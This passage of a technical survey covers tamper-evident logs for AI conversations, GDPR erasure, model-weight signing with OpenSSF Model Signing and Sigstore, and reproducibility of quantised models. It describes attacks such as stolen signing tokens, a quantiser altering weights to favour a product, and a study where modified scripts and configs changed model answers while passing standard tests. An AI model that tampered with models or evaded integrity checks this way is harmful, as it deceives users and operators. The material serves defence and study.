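r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

and the result is the same C. In practice, this protection often rests on 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind that came under suspicion in December 2026. A company able to break the curve could delete an embarrassing answer and "prove" that it had given another. No commitment can be unconditionally secure in both respects. For conversation records that may end up in court, a salted hash seems the better choice, since its secrecy should last much longer than anyone's interest in the conversation.

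### How aiAuthZ clears old records

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a working system that combines an unbroken log with deletion. aiAuthZ is a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, such as email or a file system, on a particular user's behalf. It adds every decision to a hash chain. In simplified notation, the hash of row i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ i ∥ fᵢ)

where fᵢ contains the decision and a digest, which is a hash of the content. The content itself is stored in encrypted form and does not go into hᵢ directly.

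Suppose row 41 records a user's request that an agent email a clinic about test results. Once the row is older than the company's retention period, the software clears the encrypted content and marks the row as redacted. It then adds a new row recording the redaction.

| Part of row 41 | After redaction |
|---|---|
| Row number and previous hash | Unchanged |
| Digest of the content | Unchanged |
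| Decision and the reason for it | Unchanged |
| Encrypted message and tool details | Cleared |

An auditor can still compute h41 from the parts that remain, so every later hash matches. The check would report a gap in the numbering if someone removed the whole row, or a mismatch at that row if someone changed the decision from "deny" to "allow". All 58 of Kodathala's software tests passed, including tests of redaction and of tampering with the chain.

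The chain stays valid after a redaction because the hash does not depend on the encrypted content, but it also stays valid if an employee secretly clears the content. To catch this, an auditor has to check for cleared rows with no recorded redaction, which would be suspicious. As with other logs, an operator could also rewrite the entire chain undetected unless someone outside holds a copy of its latest hash.

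Kodathala calls the method crypto-erasure, a term that usually means making encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key. aiAuthZ instead encrypts all its sensitive data with one master key, which it has to keep, and deletes the encrypted text. If a backup still contains that text, the master key will decrypt it.

Real crypto-erasure would require a separate key for each conversation. Destroying the key then makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, including copies in backups that the company cannot easily edit. Storing a 32-byte key and a 16-byte salt for each of a billion conversations would take only 48 gigabytes. Keys need careful handling because losing one by accident also destroys the conversation, which could be a personal data breach under the GDPR.

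The digest left in the row is another weakness. Kodathala describes the hash of a user's message as plain SHA-256 and mentions no salt. If the log uses the same kind of digest, someone could recover a short message after redaction by hashing likely messages until one matched. Adding a random salt to each digest, and clearing the salt along with the content, would prevent this.

The stated reason for a decision can also reveal personal data. One of Kodathala's examples, "path_denied:/etc/passwd", names the file that the agent tried to open. That file is an ordinary part of the operating system, but a reason ending in "anna-divorce.pdf" would expose personal information and remain in the log after the company had cleared everything else.

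The redaction procedure selects rows by age, which suits a company's retention policy. A person who asks for erasure a week after a conversation needs a procedure that finds their rows immediately. Kodathala lists erasure for data subjects among the system's features but explains only the age-based procedure.

### Backups, copies and metadata

Separate keys do not help if the company backs them up with the data. The following example assumes the company keeps each backup for 90 days.

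| Date | What happens | Who can read the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company backs up its conversations and keys | Anyone with access to the system or the backup |
| 3 March | The user asks for erasure, and the company destroys the key | Anyone with access to the backup |
| 10 March | A disk fails, and the company restores the backup | Anyone with access to the system or the backup |
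| 11 March | The company repeats every erasure made since 1 March | Anyone with access to the backup |
| 30 May | The backup expires | Nobody, if no other copy exists |

The company can make the repair on 11 March only if it has a list of erasures that survived the disk failure. A log of erasures kept on a separate system provides this list and can also prove good faith to an auditor. Keeping the keys in their own store, with backups that last only a few days, would be safer still. The user's conversation would then become unreadable within days, even if the encrypted text remained in backups for months.

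Unencrypted copies are harder to erase. A company may have copied parts of a conversation into a search index, a support ticket or a training dataset, and destroying the key leaves those copies readable. The GDPR requires a controller to tell everyone it has given the data to about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To do that, the company needs to know where the copies went.

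The EDPB counts encrypted personal data as personal data and warns that someone may eventually break the encryption algorithm. A thief who copied the encrypted text before the erasure could then read it. No one outside the company can confirm that it destroyed every copy of a key, so the user has to trust the company on this point, however good the log is.

Metadata, such as the account number and the time of each message, often survives erasure because it is in the log itself. Suppose a log still shows that account 17 used a cancer charity's chatbot at three in the morning on 12 nights in a row. Anyone who can link the account to a person can learn a lot about that person without reading a message. The EDPB applies storage time limits to such identifiers too, including public keys for checking signatures and the entries signed with the matching private keys. This could be a problem for Xing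 and colleagues' chat transcripts, because the record of a deletion keeps the conversation's old root under the user's signature.

The company could include the account number and time in the salted hash and store the readable versions outside the log. After erasure, the log entry would hold only a row number and 32 bytes that nobody can interpret. The EDPB describes a similar result for blockchains, in which an entry loses all meaning and remains only so that people can verify the others. The neighbouring rows would still show roughly when the company made the entry, but not for whom.

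The entry that records the erasure should contain only the row number, the date and a general reason such as "user request". If it also names the person and the subject of the conversation, the company has put back part of what it deleted.

### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

If the hash that remains after erasure is personal data, the company may have to delete it too, which would break the log. The GDPR defines personal data as information about a person who is identified or can be identified. To decide whether someone can be identified, a court considers the means people are reasonably likely to use.

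According to the EDPB, a salted hash is personal data, even if the company stores the original text elsewhere. Deleting the salt should make it impossible to link the hash to the text, provided that nobody has leaked the salt or broken the algorithm. One paragraph of the EDPB's guidelines accepts a keyed hash as proof that data existed, but another advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain. The EDPB may have meant only plain hashes in the second paragraph, but it does not specify this there.

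The EU's highest court considered a related question in 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the agency had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

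*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of its ruling, reports that such coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the codes prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient, but they can still be personal for the organisation that holds the key. The court also decided that the duty to inform people is judged from the controller's position when it collects the data, so the agency's duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

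The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, so the reasoning should also apply to private companies. The answers below are inferences from the ruling because they extend its reasoning from coded names to hashes.

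| Who holds the hash | What else they hold | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before erasure | The text and the salt | Yes |
| The company, after erasure | The account number and time | Probably, if it can still link the account to a person |
| The company, after erasure | Nothing that relates to the person | Probably not |
| An outside witness | Only the root of the whole log | Probably not |

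The last row matters most for tamper-evident logs. If a root were personal data for everyone who received it, each erasure request might require the company to recall copies from all its witnesses, and the log would lose its external anchor. The ruling makes this unlikely as long as the witnesses receive only roots.

The European Commission has proposed a second, broader Digital Omnibus, which would write a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so a company designing a log now should assume the present definition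 will stay.

### Correcting an error without hiding it

Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applicants, and the system falsely records that an applicant, Anna, left her last job after a theft. Anna asks for a correction. In an append-only log, the company can add a new entry that cancels the old one. The EDPB accepts this in some cases, even though the first entry remains visible. In other cases, it considers that correcting the data means erasing the false version.

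Anna has good reason to want more than a second entry. A manager who opens the first entry still reads that she is a thief, and may remember the accusation better than the correction. The company could reduce the harm by making its software always show the latest version and restricting access to earlier ones. Anna can also ask the company to stop using the disputed data while it investigates. But anyone with direct access to the log can still read the accusation.

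If the log holds only salted hashes, the company can replace the false text in its database, add the hash of the corrected text to the log, and destroy the old text and its salt. The log then shows when the company changed Anna's record, but nobody can use it to recover the old text.

Erasing a false record is not always in Anna's interest. If she lost a job because of the record, the original entry is her best evidence of the company's mistake. The GDPR's exception for legal claims allows the company to keep the entry, but Anna would then depend on the company she is suing to preserve it.

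The company would do better to give Anna the original text, the salt and an inclusion proof before it erases its own copy. She could later hash the text with the salt and show a court that the result leads to a root held by an outside witness. This would prove that the company once held the accusation, even though its staff could no longer read it. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her data but does not mention salts or inclusion proofs, so companies would probably provide them only voluntarily or if a new rule required it.

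If a chatbot falsely tells a user that Anna is a thief, the log is still an accurate record of what the chatbot answered. Rewriting the answer to remove the claim would make the log inaccurate and hide the error from anyone investigating the chatbot. It makes more sense to add a correction and restrict the original answer to people who need it for a complaint or an investigation. However, Anna was not part of the conversation and has no copy or receipt, so she may never learn about the false claim.

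## How model weights are signed with OpenSSF Model Signing

Published model weights are easier to protect than conversation records because they should not change after release and, if the developer has signed them, anyone who downloads them can check that they match what the developer published. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A valid OMS signature shows which key or account signed a set of files and that the files have not changed since, but it does not show that the model is safe to use.

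### Why one signature has to cover many files

A large model usually comes as a folder containing weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. The weights make up most of the data and are often split across dozens of files. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's online catalogue takes up 131 gigabytes.

A developer could sign every file separately, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that the files could then end up mismatched. For example, if version 2 of a model uses a different tokenizer from version 1, someone could combine the new weights with the old tokenizer. Every signature would be valid, although the developer never released that combination and the model would misread its input. A missing file would also go unnoticed, as with separately signed records.

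With OMS, the developer signs a manifest that lists every file and its hash. For a folder of 40 files, the hashes take up only 1,280 bytes. The software can hash several files at once, and can hash sections of a very large file separately. A user who needs only some of the files can check just those, which helps when a folder contains the same weights in several formats.

### Signing a folder

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and a free software library carries out the work with one command:

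1. The software hashes every file in the folder, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into the manifest in a standard form, so that the same folder always gives the same manifest.
3. It turns the manifest into a statement in a format called in-toto, signs the statement, and puts both into an "envelope" that keeps them together.
4. It adds whatever a user will need to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a single file called a bundle. The developer publishes the bundle beside the model.

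The signature is in its own file, so the software does not have to modify the model, and the method works for any model format.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change the weights before publication, and signing it again at publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs just before publishing. Its signature therefore protects a model on its way to the user but would not reveal a change made inside the company before signing.

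### Checking three files

To verify a model, the software first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a developer signs a folder of three files. Before a user downloads it, someone alters the configuration file and adds a small program. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

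| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the user's disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Match |
| config.json | 52ab… | e90f… | Altered |
| tokenizer.json | b348… | b348… | Match |
| helper.py | None | 19d6… | Not in the manifest |

The model fails the check even though the weights, which make up nearly all of the data, are intact. According to the library's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software builds a new manifest from the files it finds and compares it with the signed one, so an extra file also causes a mismatch. A program that checked only the three listed files would catch the altered configuration but miss helper.py, which might contain malicious code.

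The attacker could edit the manifest to match the new files, but then the signature would no longer match it. Signing the edited manifest with a different key would produce a valid signature from the wrong signer, so the library makes users specify whose signature they expect.

An attacker who controls the download site would do better to delete the bundle, which works on any user who accepts unsigned models. The attacker could also replace the whole folder, including the bundle, with an older release that has a known flaw. The old signature is still valid, so to notice the swap, the user would have to know which version to expect, for example from a hash that the developer published elsewhere.

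Harmless changes can also make a check fail. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to check that they have not added, removed or modified any files. Its verification command skips a folder and a file that belong to Git, the software many people use to download models. Skipping them is reasonable, but users who habitually exclude whatever causes an error will eventually exclude something important.

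### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

Traditionally, a developer signs models with a private key that it keeps for years. Users get the matching public key, or a certificate containing it, and use it to check the signature on every release. NVIDIA signs its models this way. The developer can keep the private key in a hardware device that signs on request without revealing the key.

Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to look after a key. The developer signs with an existing account instead:

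1. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token, which is a short-lived proof of identity. An automated build system can get a token too.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the account to a newly created public key. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes.
3. The software signs the model with the matching private key, which nobody needs afterwards.
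4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public append-only log, similar to the ones for website certificates, and the developer publishes the inclusion proof with the model.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the model after the certificate has expired. The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
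|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to protect | A private key, for years | An account or build system |
| What the user has to know | The developer's public key or certificate | The developer's account name and login provider |
| Public record of each signature | Not required | Yes |

For example, a user who checks the signature on a Granite model specifies the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login service. The user has to get these details from a reliable source, because anyone can open an account with a similar name and use it to sign a model.

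Google, which helped develop the library, recommends Sigstore as the default. It overstates the protection of the public log when it argues that the log rules out split-view attacks, "so any user would get the exact same model". A developer could sign two different models from the same account, record both in the log, and send each to a different user. Both users' checks would succeed. The log would contain evidence of this, but somebody would have to look for it and realise that the two entries were meant to be the same release.

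The doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves apply to both methods, and the library's example of a long-lived key uses P-256. The library also accepts keys on two larger curves when a hardware device holds them. Publishers can at least re-sign the same files with a newer algorithm while they still have a trustworthy copy.

### When someone steals a key or an account

If someone steals a long-lived key, every file the developer has signed with it becomes suspect, as Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out. The thief can sign files in private and put any date on them. The developer has to tell all users to reject the old key, and then has to re-sign every genuine release with a new one. Users who miss the announcement will keep accepting the thief's models.

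A stolen Sigstore token expires quickly, but an attacker may still have time to sign malicious software with it. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 84 releases of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for building software, the attackers extracted an identity token from a build machine's memory and used it to sign through Sigstore. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages* reports that the malicious code would still pass all standard integrity and signature checks.

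The attackers targeted software packages, not model weights, but OMS can use the same kind of token. Someone who controls a developer's build system could therefore sign a tampered model in the same way. SLSA traces the failure to a build system that did not isolate its tasks from one another as strictly as the highest security rating requires, even though its signatures carried that rating.

If a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, the log, like the logs of website certificates, only makes the release visible afterwards. Sigstore's developers say the log prevents such releases, but they also advise companies to watch it for signatures from their own accounts. A company that watches the log should notice an unexpected entry if it releases a model every few months, but might not if it signs hundreds of files a day.

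VentureBeat recommends that two people approve each new version of any package with more than 10,000 downloads a week. This would slow down small software updates, but large models are released rarely enough that a second approval should be little burden. The second approval would have to happen outside the build system, so that an attacker who had taken over the system could not supply both.

### Who signs and who checks

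NVIDIA says that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the library on 4 April. The OMS specification followed on 25 June, and CoSAI approved its guidance on 29 September.

Some descriptions of signing are more cautious than the announcements. An undated NVIDIA white paper describes the company as having started signing models, with the eventual goal of complete coverage. The paper may be older than the announcement, or may include other companies' models in the catalogue. IBM calls signing an experimental feature that might change and break existing tools. The October 2025 version of the library was still labelled "alpha", a term for early test software, six months after version 1.0.

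There seem to be no published figures on how often people verify the models they download. NVIDIA's instructions suggest that many users don't. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* covers NIM, the company's packaged software for running models. NIM automatically checks downloaded files against stored checksums, which are short values that reveal a damaged file. To check the signature, the user has to:

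- install two tools
- find the model's 64-character profile number and look up the matching version
- download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate
- run the verification command

A bank might verify every model's signature, but a student trying out a model at home probably won't. The automatic checksum comparison can catch a faulty download, but not an attacker who replaces both the model files and their checksums.

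Users following the instructions also download the certificate from the NVIDIA service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would still succeed. An organisation can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the certificate and treating any change to it as suspicious.

More people would benefit from signing if the checks were automatic. Many users get open models from hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, and Sigstore's developers designed the library so that a hub could verify a signature on upload and show the result on the model's page. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues want further checks when a company chooses a model for an application and when a developer uses it to train another model. But a user who relies on the hub's check has to trust the hub, so signing would not protect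 that user if the hub were dishonest. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model holds only for people who run the check themselves.

### How long it takes to hash a large model

Signing a manifest takes milliseconds, so nearly all the time is spent hashing the files. Two systems from October 2025 move the hashing from a computer's main processor to its graphics processor (GPU), where AI models usually run.

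Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, tested models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing the largest, the 8.6-gigabyte GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds on the CPU, depending on the hash function. Their system splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

| Hash function | Speed on the GPU compared with the main processor |
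|---|---|
| SHA3 | Up to 269 times as fast |
| SHA-256 | 1.1 to 30 times as fast |

The improvement is smaller for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. On a more powerful data-centre GPU, SHA-256 was up to 52 times as fast. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage somewhat, because the main processor hashed each model in sequence. Splitting the work among its 64 cores would have narrowed the gap. The GPU also produces a different hash from the one in an ordinary manifest, because it hashes the weights in memory block by block instead of hashing the whole file. A user can therefore benefit from the speed only if the developer has signed that kind of hash.

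Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, address models of 100 gigabytes or more. They report that their system, built for Intel's GPUs, cuts verification time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. This estimate is much less precise than Gan and Ghodsi's measurements, but it is plausible because the connection they describe between main memory and the GPU can carry 100 gigabytes in about three seconds.

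Their estimates for the main processor don't quite agree. They estimate that a 100-gigabyte model would take several minutes, but also that 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out to 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

Even the slower hashing speeds should be acceptable to someone who downloads a model once. At the rate of Gan and Ghodsi's slowest result, hashing the 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 would take under seven minutes, while downloading it at one gigabit per second would take more than 17. Speed matters more to a company that starts hundreds of copies of a model a day and wants to check each one.

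Hashing the weights on the GPU also improves security. If the main processor checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine could change them in between. Checking them after they reach the GPU prevents this, although the attacker could still change them later or interfere with the checking software. Spoczynski and Melara expect future hardware to protect the check.

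### Origin and behaviour

A signature is evidence of where a model came from. Google's announcement says that users can trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That assumption matters because an attacker who changes the model before the company signs it gets a valid signature on the altered model.

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code while the company was building its software. The company then signed the finished product and sent it to customers, so the intruders did not need the signing key. CoSAI nevertheless cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys.

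Insiders can do the same to a model. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern whom TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed for sabotaging an AI project. They blame such attacks on the lack of authenticity checks. A signature would help if the intern had altered a finished model, but if the intern had interfered with the training, ByteDance could have signed the model without knowing it was damaged.

A model can also behave badly without any tampering. It may give dangerous medical advice because of how its developer trained it, and its signature will still be valid. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that developers add signed claims about these, such as a score on a particular test. A signed claim can still be false, but users can prove who made it and decide whether to trust that developer again.

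The same guide seems wrong to tell developers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a signed model causes harm, the signature helps the injured person show which company released it. Signing might protect a developer from blame for a model that someone else altered, but that is a much narrower benefit.

Signing also covers only the stored model files, not the model's answers or its training data, as Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the IETF. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet never receives the weights, so they have nothing to check. Even people who run models on their own computers often use compressed copies made by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that these copies usually have no verifiable link to the signed weights.

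Developers often fine-tune a published model, training it further for a particular purpose. This changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI wants these developers to sign the new version and link it to the signature on the original. A user could then trace the model back through each stage and see who was responsible for that stage, but could not tell from the links whether the extra training had made the model worse.

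### Releases that are only partly signed

An OMS signature can cover a whole folder, but a developer may sign only the weights, even though other files also affect the model's answers. A template determines how the software presents a user's question to the model, a script may reformat the answer before the user sees it, and a configuration file contains settings for both.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what someone could do by changing only these files. They prepared a script and a configuration file that together altered a model's answers without changing its weights. The alterations were deliberately harmless, such as an added banner or disclaimer. In their main test of five models, the alterations appeared in 91% to 100% of answers without defences.

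When only the weights and other program files were signed, the change still appeared in 75% to 82% of answers. A signature has no effect on files it doesn't cover, so it is not clear why the figure fell. The paper attributes such differences to how the software displayed and filtered the answers, so the drop should not count as protection.

Ordinary testing might not reveal the change either. On six of seven standard tests, the models' scores changed by less than two percentage points. A company that checked the signature on the weights and then ran its usual tests could conclude that nothing was wrong.

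Signing the script and the configuration file along with the weights blocks the attack, as in the three-file example. But it does not help if the person who signs the folder also wrote the malicious script. It also does not cover templates that a company adds itself or copies from another website.

Arif and colleagues therefore propose a second check while the model is running. Their software compares the script with a trusted copy, blocks it if the two differ, and records the result. Someone still has to read the script and decide whether to make it the trusted copy. This is more realistic for a script than for the weights, because a programmer can read a script, which may be only a page long.

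## Quantised models, where the file that runs is not the file that was signed

The compressed copies that many people run on their own computers have different hashes from the original weights, so the developer's signature does not cover them. To confirm that a copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file, but publishers rarely give enough information to do this reliably.

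### How quantisation makes a model smaller

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A popular tool for this comes with llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. According to the tool's documentation, llama.cpp's *quantize*, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 shrinks from 32.1 gigabytes to 4.9. The program needs about as much memory as the file takes up on disk, so the original is too big for most laptops but the smaller version fits. The loss of precision can make the model slightly less accurate.

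The tool divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then stores every weight as a small whole number, its code. In simplified form, the model later recovers the weight as

weight ≈ scale × code

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.2501 and 0.52, and the tool sets the scale to 0.1. The codes are 3, −1, 3 and 5, so the model runs with 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

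For many formats, the tool searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. It can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. The matrix shows which weights matter most, so the tool can store those more accurately.

### What a signature on the compressed file proves

Suppose a developer signs a model's original weights. Someone else quantises them, changes a few thousand weights so that the model favours a certain product, and signs the result. The second signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether they did anything besides quantise the model.

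Labels inside a quantised file don't prove which model it came from. Quantised models for llama.cpp come in GGUF, a file format defined by the related ggml project. A GGUF file can name its original model and who quantised it, but these fields are plain text and anyone can write anything in them. Adding the original's hash would not help, because a dishonest publisher could copy that too. Liu and Tsai therefore argue that a checker has to quantise the original again and compare the hashes.

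Developers could avoid much of the problem by quantising and signing their own models, since users already trust them for the originals. This would probably cover only the most popular versions. One publisher in Liu and Tsai's study offers 23 quantised versions of a single small model. Other repositories contain fine-tuned models that the original developer has little reason to sign.

### What 198 popular repositories disclose

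In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each one, they picked a representative file and looked for:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantising software
- the importance matrix, if the publisher had used one
- details of the build environment, such as the type of processor, the arithmetic settings, and the compiler that turned the software's source code into a working program

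None of the 198 repositories recorded enough to meet this standard. For 148 of them, the weights and any importance matrix were available, and only the software version and environment were missing. The figure of 148 is generous because it counts a fine-tuned model as having a source if its base model is public. Only 111 repositories passed when Liu and Tsai required a full-precision GGUF file in the repository itself.

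GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, which makes the zero less surprising. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched publishers' description pages for their models. Nineteen pages named the release of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor or the rounding setting that turned out to matter. Publishers disclose little, but the files may still be possible to rebuild, because a checker can try likely environments until the hashes match.

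### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all from a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository had a four-bit and an eight-bit version of a Qwen model. Using only the published inputs and the description pages, they reproduced one of the eight. They then added two settings that the pages left out.

One setting was the recipe, the publisher's choice of how precisely to store each of the few hundred tables, called tensors, that hold a model's weights. The four-bit files had the label "Q4_K_M", which suggests a standard mixture of precisions, but the publisher had used a different one for three of the four models. The other setting was whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

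The table shows which files matched on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and on arm64, which is common in phones and recent Apple computers.

| Model | File | Description page only | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Four-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Eight-bit | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Four-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Eight-bit | No | Yes | No |
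| Qwen3.5-4B | Four-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Eight-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four-bit | No | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Eight-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **1 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **5 of 8** |

Most of the improvement came from the recipe. On x86, newer releases of llama.cpp already use the right rounding by default, so only the recipe was missing. A checker can recover it without the publisher's help, because each file's header lists the precision of every tensor. The same thing happened with one of IBM's Granite models, where 263 of 363 tensors in the four-bit file matched without the recipe and all matched with it.

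The two extra failures on arm64 were trivial. In each file, one of the 335 tensors differed because the two kinds of processor store a block of zeros with different codes, but the recovered weights are zero either way.

The four-bit file of the 7B model was harder to reproduce. Its publisher had used an older release of the quantisation program, which adapts to the exact machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best one matched 170 of the 339 tensors.

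They also found that a checker needs the publisher's own importance matrix. When they recomputed one from the same model and sample text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised model.

### Rounding once or twice

Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, so they round. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single operation that rounds only at the end. If they use two separate operations, they round after the multiplication and again after the addition. NVIDIA illustrates the difference by calculating x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, with five significant digits.

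| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Round twice | 1.0008² = 1.00160064, which rounds to 1.0016. Then subtract 1. | 0.0016000 |
| Round once | 1.00160064 − 1 = 0.00160064, which then rounds. | 0.0016006 |

Rounding once is more accurate here, but the international standard for computer arithmetic permits both methods. Arm's *Precision and floating-point instruction considerations* shows that Clang, a widely used compiler, combines the two steps by default on Arm processors but not on x86. The same source code can therefore give slightly different results on the two types of processor.

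During quantisation, such a difference can change which scale the tool chooses. Suppose one machine chooses 0.1 for the block described earlier and another chooses 0.1001. For the third weight, the first machine calculates

0.2501 ÷ 0.1 = 2.501

and stores 3, while the second calculates

0.2501 ÷ 0.1001 ≈ 2.4985

and stores 2. The recovered weight is then 0.3 on one machine and about 0.2 on the other. Most real differences are much smaller than this, but any difference at all gives the file a new hash.

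With the default settings, three of the four formats Liu and Tsai tested gave different files on the two types of processor. The same program on the same machine gave an identical file every time, so the differences were not random. In July 2026 a developer had proposed a compiler setting for llama.cpp that makes it always round twice. With this setting, all four formats matched across the two processors.

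The setting reduces accuracy very little. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which is small enough to be due to chance. Liu and Tsai measured it on only one model of 1.5 billion parameters, in one format. Even if other models lost several times as much accuracy, being able to verify them would be worth the loss. The proposal was still open in September.

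### What Debian does differently

Most people install software that someone else has compiled, and they cannot easily tell whether it matches the published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy.

Debian, a free operating system, has worked on making its packages reproducible for more than a decade. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports that 96.9% of packages in its "bookworm" release were reproducible in tests that deliberately varied the build conditions. In a newer test, Debian's developers rebuild the packages that users download and check whether the two match. For the next release, 97.2% of the packages specific to ordinary PC processors did. *Bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now keeps new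 packages that fail the test out of the next release unless they get an exception.

Comparing Debian's 96.9% with zero out of 198 makes quantised models look worse than they are. The Debian figure measures successful rebuilds, while zero is the number of publishers who disclosed everything a rebuild might need. Debian also saves a record of the build environment for its packages, and the project has fixed more than 4,300 reproducibility bugs.

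Software that has not had this attention often fails to rebuild identically too. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, describes a study in which two automated tools tried to rebuild popular Python packages. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published packages.

Rebuilding also gets harder with time. In another study that the project describes, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. About 17% no longer built at all, mostly because software they depended on was missing. It therefore makes sense to rebuild a quantised model soon after its release, while the right tools are still easy to find.

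Differences between software builds often come from dates and folder names, which Debian developers can standardise or remove without affecting the program. This method does not work for quantised models, because the differences are in the weights themselves. The publisher has to either use settings that produce the same weights everywhere or record the environment precisely enough for others to recreate it.

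### Checking a random sample

A checker could save work by rebuilding only a random sample of the model. llama.cpp packs its blocks into groups of 256 weights, and the publisher could put the hashes of all the groups into a Merkle tree. If the tree's root is released before the checker chooses the sample, the publisher cannot repair the chosen groups afterwards.

Suppose a dishonest publisher has altered 1% of the groups, the same share as in the earlier example of unjustified redactions. The chance that 299 random checks all land on unaltered groups is

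0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

so 299 checks have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one altered group. This number is almost the same for any large model.

Smaller changes are much harder to find. The table is for a model with seven billion parameters, which has about 27 million groups.

| Altered groups | Share of the model | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 1% | 299 |
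| 2,700 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.0004% | About 800,000 |
| 1 | 0.000004% | About 25.7 million |

With 100 altered groups, the inclusion proofs alone could take more than 600 megabytes. The checker also needs the matching parts of the original weights. If the developer signed a single hash for all the weights, the checker has to download all of them, about 14 gigabytes, to confirm that any part is genuine, so rebuilding the whole model would be simpler.

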